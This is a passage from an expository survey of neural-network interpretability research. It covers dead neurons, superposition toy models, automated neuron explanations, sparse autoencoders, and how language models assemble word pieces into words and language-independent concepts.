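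Dead neurons are harder to reconcile with superposition. If features share neurons because there are more features than neurons, training should use all of the neurons. But a ReLU neuron that never fires receives no gradient, so training can't easily revive it. Many of the dead neurons may therefore be accidents of training rather than spare capacity.

The methods also have different limitations. A probe can find a concept neuron, but only for a concept that someone has thought of and labeled. Counting triggers requires no labels, but it can't recognize concepts. A neuron that fires on 500 tokens would fail the test whether those tokens all relate to music or are a random mixture. The count also ignores how strongly a neuron fires, so a few weak firings on other words disqualify a neuron that responds strongly to only one.

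### Gated models since 2025

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) counted a neuron in a gated model as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1, because gated neurons almost never have an activation of exactly zero. For OPT, they counted a neuron as dead only if its activation was always exactly zero. They checked three layers of each model on five datasets, including film reviews and reading-comprehension questions.

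| Model | Neuron type | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GeLU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | Gated | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | Gated | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | Gated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The OPT result agrees with the earlier study, and Phi-2 shows that dead neurons don't require ReLU. The gated models had practically none.

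However, the threshold may exaggerate the difference. GeLU's output is within 0.1 of zero for any input below about −1.5, while Swish, the function in these gated models, needs an input below about −3.5. A neuron whose input always fell between those two values would therefore count as dead in Phi-2 and alive in Llama. Three layers per model are also too few to rule out dead neurons in the other layers.

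Some training methods can produce dead neurons in gated models. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with Muon, a popular optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Muon computes the change for a whole weight matrix at once, which can leave some neurons in an MLP layer with very small updates. Those neurons learn and contribute little, so their updates stay small until they are effectively dead. The researchers found such neurons in every open Muon-trained model they inspected, mostly in the early layers. They found none in layers made up of many small MLPs.

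When the group equalized the updates across neurons, the neurons stayed alive and the models performed better. This suggests that, at least in those models, dead neurons are wasted capacity rather than a sign that early layers have more neurons than they need. The finding doesn't explain the OPT results, because OPT is older than Muon.

A penalty on activations can have a similar effect. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to keep most activations at zero. At the recommended penalty, more than 30 percent of neurons didn't fire once in a training step of about a million tokens, and stronger penalties raised that share. Whether large models have many dead early neurons therefore depends on the activation function, the optimizer and the training objective.

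None of these three studies repeated the count of token and n-gram detectors, so that finding still rests mainly on OPT. Gerstner and Schütze found some indirect evidence about suppression in the weights of 12 gated models. In the early and middle layers, neurons tended to write in a direction similar to one they read, which strengthens what is already in the residual stream. In later layers, they tended to write in the opposite direction. Voita and colleagues had found suppression in the first half of OPT. Both results could be right, because token detectors are too few to have much effect on what is typical of a layer's neurons. Checking this directly would require choosing a threshold for firing and counting positive and negative activations separately.

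## Why researchers turned from neurons to learned features, 2022 to 2025

Some researchers searched ordinary models for readable neurons, but others concluded that the neuron was the wrong unit to study. Experiments on tiny networks in 2022 showed that superposition can arise during training. In 2023, an attempt to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL produced mostly poor descriptions. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find units in a small model's activations that were much easier to interpret than its neurons.

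### When a small network stores more features than it has dimensions

Superposition is hard to demonstrate in a language model because nobody knows which features the model uses. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got around this by training tiny networks on made-up features. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a shorter vector h with only m entries, and then rebuild it:

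h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. To read the features back, the network multiplies h by the transpose of W, adds a bias b, and sets negative results to zero. Training minimizes the squared error, with a weight I_i for the importance of each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Without the ReLU, or when every feature is always present, the network represents only the m most important features. With the ReLU, it stores extra features in overlapping directions as features become rarer, beginning with the less important ones.

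The reason is easiest to see with two equally important features and a single dimension. Each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S. If the network keeps the first feature and always outputs the average value of the second, its expected error is the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4.

The network could instead use W = (1, −1) and store the first feature minus the second, as in the example from Shi and colleagues near the start. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.6, h is 0.6. The network then outputs 0.6 for the first feature, and the ReLU turns −0.6 into 0 for the second, so both outputs are correct. If both features are present, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected error is therefore p²/3.

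| Chance that a feature is present | Error if the network ignores the second | Error if it stores the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

With these weights, storing both features is better if each is present less than about 57 percent of the time. In the experiments, trained networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features often settled into pairs that shared a dimension and pointed in opposite directions. Others formed triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is at least partly specific to their toy networks.

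This network resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer. No activation function acts on h, so h has no privileged basis. The main experiment therefore shows that training can produce superposition, but not that superposition makes MLP neurons polysemantic. The group also trained a network to compute absolute values in superposition, which is closer to what an MLP layer does. They say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

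If it carries over, a researcher could search a trained model's activations for the features' directions instead of examining neurons one at a time.

### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Before that approach took over, OpenAI tried to interpret single neurons at a much larger scale. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, both to describe neurons and to grade the descriptions. They applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) summarizes the first half of the procedure:

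1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation on each token. GPT-4 writes a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of ten excerpts. Five of these contain top activations and five are random.
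4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and a score of 0 means that the description was no help.

Explanations of neurons scored only 0.15 on average, and scores were lower in deeper layers, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). OpenAI's shorter account of its paper, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the high-scoring neurons were not very interesting.

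A later audit counted about 1,700 neurons whose GPT-4 explanations scored above 0.8, or 0.6 percent of the total. People often quote 1.7 percent as the share of neurons that GPT-4 explained well. That would be about 5,200 neurons, so if the figure refers to these scores, it must be based on a lower threshold.

A neuron may score low because it is polysemantic, because it represents something for which people have no word, or because GPT-4 wrote a bad description of a simple neuron. OpenAI found that human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's scores improved when it looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations. But human explanations also scored low, so a better writer wouldn't have solved the whole problem. The average score of 0.15 shows that one short description of a neuron's top activations usually predicts its behavior badly, but it doesn't measure how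 many neurons have several meanings.

### An audit of the best descriptions

High scores were also unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They read each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

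To test whether neurons fire on the phrases that fit their descriptions, researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each into a sentence. To test whether the descriptions cover everything that makes the neurons fire, they searched a large body of text for phrases that made each neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. The neurons fired on 64 percent of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50 percent of the phrases that made the neurons fire. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions contain some information about their neurons.

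One neuron had the description "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, described as responding to four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003 in the printed examples. Both neurons may respond to only some members of the category, or to a context in which those members often occur, even though their descriptions alone would make them look like concept neurons.

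The audit counts any activation above zero as firing. This is a strict test because GPT-4 wrote the descriptions for a neuron's strongest activations, yet even a weak response to an unrelated word counts as an error. But the low threshold also makes the 64 percent look worse, because the neuron didn't fire even weakly on the remaining phrases.

Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions could score so well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000" and "2001". The description is wrong half the time it applies. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is only about 0.5 percent, and if none does, the score can be perfect. EleutherAI, a group that studies open language models, also found that this kind of score favors overly broad descriptions. Among the 300 neurons, the score correlated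 at −0.1 with F1, so it was useless for ranking them.

The audit also tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. A typical task would be completing "The year after 2023 is". The researchers would run the model on one year, replace the activation of a supposed year neuron with its activation on another year, and check whether the answer changed to match the second year. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. One neuron may be too small a part of the computation to change the answer, as with the six neurons for "an" in Llama-3.1-8B, but calling one of the audited neurons "the neuron for years" would still be misleading.

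Better descriptions of the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly would still leave much of its effect unexplained. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that activate it more weakly are often very different, and researchers can't reliably predict them from the strongest ones.

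### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues instead looked for new directions in the activations and asked whether these were easier to interpret than neurons. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network with one hidden layer. Here, x is the vector of the 512 neuron activations at one position in the text. The encoder computes a list of feature activations f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

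f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and has length 1. The vectors b_d and b_e are biases. Training minimizes the average, over many positions, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activation of all features, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 3, and the autoencoder has one feature for each neuron and one that points halfway between them. It can rebuild (3, 3) from the two single-neuron features with a total activation of 6, or from the halfway feature alone with an activation of 4.24. The penalty therefore favors the halfway feature. If those neurons often fire together, the autoencoder will tend to learn a feature for the combination. The columns of W_d need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the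 penalty by making the activations tiny and the columns long.

The group trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 features. One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 percent of the tokens in the data, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. The group searched the neurons' top 20 examples for Arabic script and found one example, for one neuron. The neuron whose activations were most similar to the feature's activations responded to a mixture of foreign languages.

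Another feature responds to base64, as did a neuron in the one-layer SoLU model. The best-matching neuron in this ReLU model also fired on code, HTML and parts of web addresses, and its correlation with the feature was just 0.18. The same concept can apparently have its own neuron in one model and be spread over many neurons in another.

Bricken and colleagues picked these features because a program can easily recognize the text they respond to. To find out how typical the features were, one researcher rated a random selection of features and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, divided into up to 11 intervals, because the group had come to distrust the examples with the highest activations. He gave up to 14 points based on how confident he was in his interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fit the examples and the direct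 logit effects. He rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater couldn't form a guess about it. About a third of ordinary neurons passed the earlier SoLU test, but its raters saw only strong activations, so neurons did worse here partly because the test was stricter.

A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, though it comes from one rater and one very small model. A layer with only 512 neurons has to represent far more features per neuron than a wide layer does, which probably makes its neurons unusually hard to interpret. The group also left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they never or almost never fired.

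In automated tests, Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote descriptions of features and neurons and then predicted activations from those descriptions. Its predictions were significantly better for features. It also guessed which tokens a unit would make more likely, with 74 percent accuracy for features and 58 percent for neurons, where 50 percent is chance. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) points out that Anthropic's activation test uses much shorter excerpts than OpenAI's, which biases it toward units that rarely fire. Sparse autoencoders are designed to learn such units, so some of the features' advantage on that test may come from the scoring.

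Interpretable features would be of limited use if they left out most of what the layer does. When the group replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the reduction in loss that the layer provides. The largest autoencoder raised this to 94.5 percent but needed 256 features for every neuron.

The features also recurred across models. When a second autoencoder was trained on a transformer that differed only in its random initialization, the median correlation between a feature and its closest counterpart was 0.72. The median for neurons was 0.46. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Nanda reported a similar experiment on another one-layer model. About 4 percent of his features lay mostly along a single neuron, another 4 percent used two to ten neurons, and the other 92 percent were spread over many. But the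 directions weren't completely random with respect to the neurons, so he concluded that the neuron basis is still somewhat special.

### A hundred features for "the"

Many learned features combine a token with a context, so they don't cleanly separate tokens from concepts. One autoencoder had over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. The feature for "the" in mathematical prose makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. With more features available, the autoencoder learns narrower versions, such as one for "the" in machine learning texts, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

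Like the SoLU neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, these features fall between token and concept.

A feature for "the" in physics text can raise the logits of physics nouns alone. If the model instead represented "the" and the topic separately, their effects would add. Suppose "the" adds 2 to the logits of all nouns, and a physics context adds 2 to the logits of all physics words. After "the" in a physics text, physics nouns would gain 4, but physics verbs and nouns from other fields would still gain 2 each. Bricken and colleagues think this is part of the reason features for such combinations exist. They also consider the possibility that the autoencoder created some of them, because the penalty is often smaller for one active feature than for two.

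The number of features an autoencoder learns also affects whether they look like token features. Small autoencoders learned many features that fired on every occurrence of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. This puzzled the researchers, since a model has simpler ways to predict what follows a given token than using its MLP layer. In larger autoencoders, they found many features for "P", each firing in different contexts. Similarly, the single base64 feature in the smallest autoencoder became three in the one with 4,096 features. One of these responds mainly to letters and another to digits. The third confused the researchers until they decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text.

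The group calls this feature splitting and suspects that models contain clusters of closely related features, which a small autoencoder can only summarize. If so, we can't use an autoencoder to determine how many concepts a model has, or whether it represents the token "P" or a set of more specific things, because the answer depends partly on how many features the researcher gave the autoencoder.

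### Why sparsity in training wasn't enough

Bricken and colleagues used the earlier example of one neuron and four features to explain why training for sparsity, the approach behind SoLU, can still produce polysemantic neurons. A slightly larger example shows that the loss function causes this problem, which persists even when every neuron fires rarely.

Suppose each text contains exactly one of 100 equally common features, and each feature determines a different next token. The layer has ten neurons, and exactly one fires on each text. If nine neurons each represent one feature and the tenth fires on the other 91, the model predicts the next token perfectly in 9 percent of texts and narrows it to 91 candidates in the rest. If each neuron instead fires on a different ten features, the model narrows the next token to ten candidates in every text.

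If a model splits its probability evenly among s tokens, including the correct one, its cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, is ln s. Squared error adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, which gives (s − 1)/s for the same prediction.

| Loss | Clean design | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.91 × ln 91 ≈ 4.10 | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 |
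| Squared error | 0.91 × 90/91 = 0.90 | 9/10 = 0.90 |

Cross-entropy strongly favors the mixed design, in which every neuron has ten meanings. Superposition is not the cause, because no two neurons fire together. Squared error favors neither design, though it can favor the clean one if some features matter more than others. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, which is one reason the group thinks their features can be cleaner than a language model's neurons.

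The argument gives a convincing reason not to expect sparsity alone to produce one feature per neuron. It is less informative about how confusing the resulting neurons must be. In this example, any ten features can share a neuron equally well, because every feature predicts a different token. In real text, many features have similar continuations. Grouping those features would lower the loss further, and a person might recognize such a group as one broad concept.

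### Similar scores for random networks

By 2025, sparse autoencoders were a standard tool, and researchers often judged them by how well a language model could describe their features. A basic check on this method is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of the trained models and of copies with random weights, some of which kept the trained token embeddings.

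They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a Llama model describe them. They then gave the Llama model texts with certain tokens marked, and it had to judge from the description whether those tokens activate the feature. Trained and random models scored similarly in many settings, particularly the larger models. Scores were close to chance only for a control in which each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, which left nothing consistent to describe.

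Good descriptions are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar illusion in BERT, where random directions also had coherent top examples. In both cases, patterns can appear because the text itself is structured.

A second measurement did separate the models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated p_t, the share of its total activation that fell on token t in its top examples, and then the entropy

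H = −Σ_t p_t ln p_t

The entropy is 0 if the feature fires on only one token, and about 3 if its activation is spread evenly over 20. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. The autoencoders trained on the random models mostly found features for one or a few tokens, which are easy to describe and so get good scores.

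This is evidence that training moves representations away from individual tokens as depth increases. But high entropy alone doesn't indicate a concept. The control with inconsistent embeddings had high entropy in every layer because its features fired on many different tokens with no describable pattern. A concept feature should fire on many tokens and have a description that predicts which ones.

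A random network still passes on much of the structure in its input, so Heap and colleagues allow that the autoencoders may be describing that structure correctly. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023, shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between the trained and random versions of their smaller models, so model size may explain part of the disagreement.

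Tests of how features affect the model's output are a better answer, because the autoencoder is not trained on that output. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues switched off the Arabic feature, and the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. When they held a feature at a high value, the model wrote text that fit their interpretation of it. Features that reflected only patterns in the input would not be expected to have these effects. However, they ran their most detailed checks on a few hand-picked features, whereas the scores that Heap and colleagues question are averages over random samples.

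The random-network result from Heap and colleagues doesn't strengthen the case for studying neurons, because they didn't score neurons and worked on the residual stream, which has no neurons in the usual sense.

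## How word pieces become words and meanings, 2023 to 2026

The SoLU examples and the word-pair neurons in Pythia suggested that early layers join word pieces into words, but they covered only a few dozen cases. Starting in 2024, several groups tested this process, called detokenization, on thousands of words. Most of them studied the residual stream, whole MLP layers or attention heads, so their results show more about what a model does with word pieces than about which neurons do it.

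### Detecting a whole word at its last token

A model that reads from left to right can't identify the word "unhappiness" until it reaches the last piece, so any representation of the whole word should appear in the residual stream at that position. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether the vector there differs between words and nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens while keeping typical endings such as "ing" last. In each layer of Llama-2-7B, they classified each item as a word or nonword using the four labeled examples with the most similar vectors. Accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 percent in layer 13.

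To check whether the classifier had only learned which pieces often occur together, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where the pieces so far also often occur together but the word is incomplete. Accuracy was only 61 percent. The last token has more pieces before it, which could make it easier to classify, but 53 percent of the words had just two tokens. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on longer items, it must have classified at least about 79 percent of the two-token items correctly (assuming that the nonwords had the same mix of lengths).

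The group then tested whether the vector identifies the particular word. They split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". Because "cats" has its own embedding, they could compare the vector at "ts" with every embedding in the vocabulary and check whether "cats" was the closest. They did the same for words with typos, which the tokenizer usually splits.

Words that always take several tokens have no single embedding. For these words, the researchers used a new prompt to ask the model to repeat a word twice. They inserted the last token's vector into that prompt and checked whether the model wrote out all the pieces.

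| Input to Llama-2-7B | Word recovered in the best layer | In at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token word cut into pieces | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| Single-token word with a typo | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Word that always takes several tokens | 64% (layers 5 to 7) | 77.4% |

Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed similar trends. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that models have an inner lexicon, a store of known words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They suggest that the 22.6 percent of multi-token words that the model never repeated may be missing from this lexicon.

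However, the repetition test does not distinguish a vector that represents a word from one that just holds its pieces side by side. The model might be able to write "un", "h" and "appiness" from either.

### What attention and the MLP layers contribute

Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in 5,571 two-token words to see how the pieces form a word. The second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and then its attention fell by up to 90 percent. By comparison, single-token words attended less to the token before them in the early layers and more in later ones. The model seems to collect the pieces of a word early and then make little use of them.

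The group also took words with typos and compared each MLP layer's output with the vocabulary's embeddings. The correctly spelled word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before the residual stream. For 70 percent of words, it was the closest match to the output of at least one MLP layer (the paper's introduction gives 85 percent).

They then removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which affected about 5 percent of layers, or one or two per word. For words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", the share they could recover from the stream fell from 85 to 18 percent. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. This test is partly circular, because the researchers removed the outputs that pointed toward the word's embedding and then checked whether the stream still pointed there.

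In a second test, which avoids that problem, the researchers cut country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital. The model answered 95 percent of questions correctly with intact names and 88 percent with split ones. Accuracy fell to 74 percent when they removed random MLP outputs and to 41 percent when they removed the outputs that matched the country's name, so later steps depend on those outputs.

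One neuron dedicated to the word could produce such an output, but so could a set of polysemantic neurons like those for "social security" in Pythia. The experiments don't distinguish these cases.

### Adding the words to the vocabulary

If the vector at the last token represents the whole word, the model should be able to use it as an ordinary vocabulary entry. Kaplan and colleagues took each new word's vector from the earliest layer where the repetition test succeeded. They converted it into an input embedding and an output embedding, using linear maps fitted on existing single-token words. They then trained two small corrections, shared by all the new words, on 20 million tokens while keeping the rest of the model frozen.

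For comparison, they started from the average of the pieces' embeddings and trained the same way. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B predicted the next token correctly over all words, old and new.

| Text | Original vocabulary | New words from averaged pieces | New words from the model's own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
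| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The model's own vectors worked much better than the averages, so they contain information about the word that averaging its pieces doesn't provide. The number of tokens the model had to process fell by 10.5 to 14.5 percent.

The model used the new entries less readily when writing English. When the next word in English Wikipedia had a new entry, the model predicted the new token 17.1 percent of the time. This rises to 28.4 percent if the word's old first piece also counts as correct, compared with 32.2 percent for the original model. In Arabic, where the tokenizer splits words into many more pieces, the model predicted the new token 40.2 percent of the time and almost never predicted the old first piece.

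### Forgetting the pieces

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for the loss of information about a word's pieces as a sign that the model had formed the whole word. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", neither of which is related in meaning to guarding. Once the model has a representation of the whole word, information about the pieces is of little use, and the model may overwrite it.

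They trained linear probes to identify the current token, or a neighboring one, from the residual stream at a given position. They used a separate probe for each layer and each distance to the target token, trained on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text. They then tested the probes on the names of people, places and works, and on about 80,000 final tokens of multi-token words from Wikipedia.

At the last token of a name or word, the probes' accuracy in identifying the current and preceding tokens fell quickly in the early layers, but it did not at other tokens. For single-token names, the probes still identified the token before the name nearly 100 percent of the time. The drop was also much smaller at the first and middle tokens of long names, so the probes weren't simply bad at recognizing the kinds of tokens that occur in names. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern.

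A probe can fail even when the information is still present, because the information may no longer be in the form the probe learned to read. In the repetition test, Kaplan and colleagues could get the model to write most words out again, although at similar depths in the same model the probe can no longer read a word's pieces from its last vector. A vector that identifies the word as a unit could explain both results, since the model could still spell the word from it. If the vector held the pieces side by side, the probe should still be able to read them.

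Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for finding words automatically. Let δ(t, i) be the fall between layers 1 and 9 in the probability that the probe at token t gives to the correct token i places away. For a sequence of n tokens, the score is

1/(1 + 2n) × [ δ(last token, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i) ]

The sum covers every token t in the sequence and the two tokens before it (i = −1 and −2). A term counts positively if the forgotten token is inside the sequence and negatively if it is outside.

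Suppose that at "rolling", the probabilities fall by 0.7 for "rolling", 0.6 for "pat", and only 0.1 for each token before the word. "Patrolling" then scores (0.7 + 0.6 − 0.3)/5 = 0.20. The longer sequence "were patrolling" scores 0.17, and "rolling" alone scores 0 because the probability for "pat", which is outside it, also fell.

The score is a poor way to find multi-token words. With Llama-2-7B, 44.9 percent of the sequences it recovered from Wikipedia were multi-token words or names, and these were fewer than 2 percent of all such items in the text. With Llama-3-8B, only 5 percent of the recovered sequences were words or names. That model has a vocabulary four times as large, so more words are single tokens, and the recovered sequences included longer phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". The average effect is therefore much better established than the score's accuracy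 on any particular sequence.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Copying can also show whether a model uses whole words. Induction heads, a well-known type of attention head, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy a whole word at once. They scored each head as follows, using words such as "waxwing", whose tokens are "w", "ax" and "wing":

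1. Write a prompt with a random sequence of tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, the same random sequence again, and "w".
2. Write a second prompt with different random tokens in place of everything before the line break, so that there is no "waxwing" to copy.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace one head's output at the token before the final "w" with its output from the first prompt.
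4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

A head that copies only the next token would promote "w" at that position. If it also promotes "ax" one step later, it has probably carried information about the whole word. The score averages the increase over 1,024 names. To find token-copying heads, the researchers used random tokens instead of names and measured the effect on the next token.

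Few heads scored highly on both. Heads with high concept scores tended to attend to the last token of the upcoming word, where the detokenization experiments had found the word's representation. The best heads raised the second token of a name more than three times as much as any head raised the second of two random tokens, so these heads don't simply copy any run of tokens.

The researchers then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages while the model worked through lists of ten words.

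| Task in Llama-2-7B | Concept-copying heads off | Token-copying heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Translate words, give synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little effect |
| Copy random tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |

Both interventions leave English words intact because the model can still copy them. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B but less clear for Pythia-6.9B.

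Without its top 32 token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B turned a Python loop into a more compact expression with the same purpose. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury may lead someone to read "canary" as "parrot".

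These results concern attention heads, which move a word's representation from one position to another. They show that the model uses these representations, but they don't identify which neurons build them.

### Book and lemon

Recognizing "Buch" as a German word is different from representing a book. If a model represents the meaning, it should be able to use the same representation in any language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* by copying residual stream vectors from one translation prompt to another, a method called activation patching.

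In their main example, the researchers use a source prompt for translating the German word for "book" into Italian and a target prompt for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Each prompt starts with five sample translations. The researchers run Llama-2-7B on the source prompt, save the vectors, and insert them into the run on the target prompt.

| Where they insert the vectors | Layers | Answer |
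|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, one layer at a time | 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| | 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| | 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |
| Last token of the word to translate, from a given layer onward | 0 to 15 | "Book" in Chinese |
| | 16 to 31 | "Lemon" in Chinese |

By layer 12, the vector at the end of the prompt already carries the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the word to translate. Inserting it into the target prompt therefore makes the model answer "limone", because the model still gets "lemon" from the rest of that prompt. A few layers later, the vector also carries the word, so inserting it changes the answer to "libro".

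Inserting the vectors at the word's position changes "lemon" to "book" without changing the output language. This stops working from layer 16 onward because attention has already moved information about the word to the end of the prompt.

This doesn't yet prove that the concept is independent of language. The model could have translated a specifically German version of "book" into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors for "book" from five prompts with different input languages, including Russian and Chinese. If each vector is the sum of a shared part for the concept, z_book, and a part for its language, the average is

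z_book + (z_German + z_Dutch + z_Chinese + z_Spanish + z_Russian)/5

Averaging across five languages keeps the concept at full strength while reducing each language's contribution to a fifth. The researchers expected the average to be incoherent if the model had a separate representation of the concept for each language.

The average worked better than a single vector. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such gain, so the improvement doesn't come simply from averaging out noise. The group found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Qwen-1.5-7B. A model given the averaged vector for a concept could also write a sensible definition of it.

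The result would also fit a model with separate but very similar vectors for each language, because their average would lie close to all of them. In either case, later layers treat versions of a word from different languages as nearly interchangeable. But the tested words were simple and mostly easy to picture, and Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't test concepts tied to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

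Feucht and colleagues later connected this result to their work on attention heads. When they moved the outputs of the 80 heads with the highest concept-copying scores from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7B wrote the first prompt's word in Chinese. Moving the outputs of a different group of heads, which carry information about the task, changed the output language but not the word.

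### Neurons for particular languages

If the middle of a model works largely with shared meanings, the neurons for individual languages should be mostly near the input and output. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) searched for these neurons by running models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. For each neuron, they recorded the share of each language's tokens on which it fired. They then divided these shares by their sum and calculated the entropy of the result. Heap and colleagues later used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation spread over tokens.

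A neuron that fires equally often in all seven languages has an entropy of ln 7, or 1.95. One that fires on 90 percent of French tokens and 1 percent of tokens in each other language has an entropy of about 0.35. The researchers selected the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, and also required them to fire often in at least one language. In Llama-2-70B, this meant firing on at least 51.5 percent of that language's tokens, so none of the selected neurons can detect only a single word.

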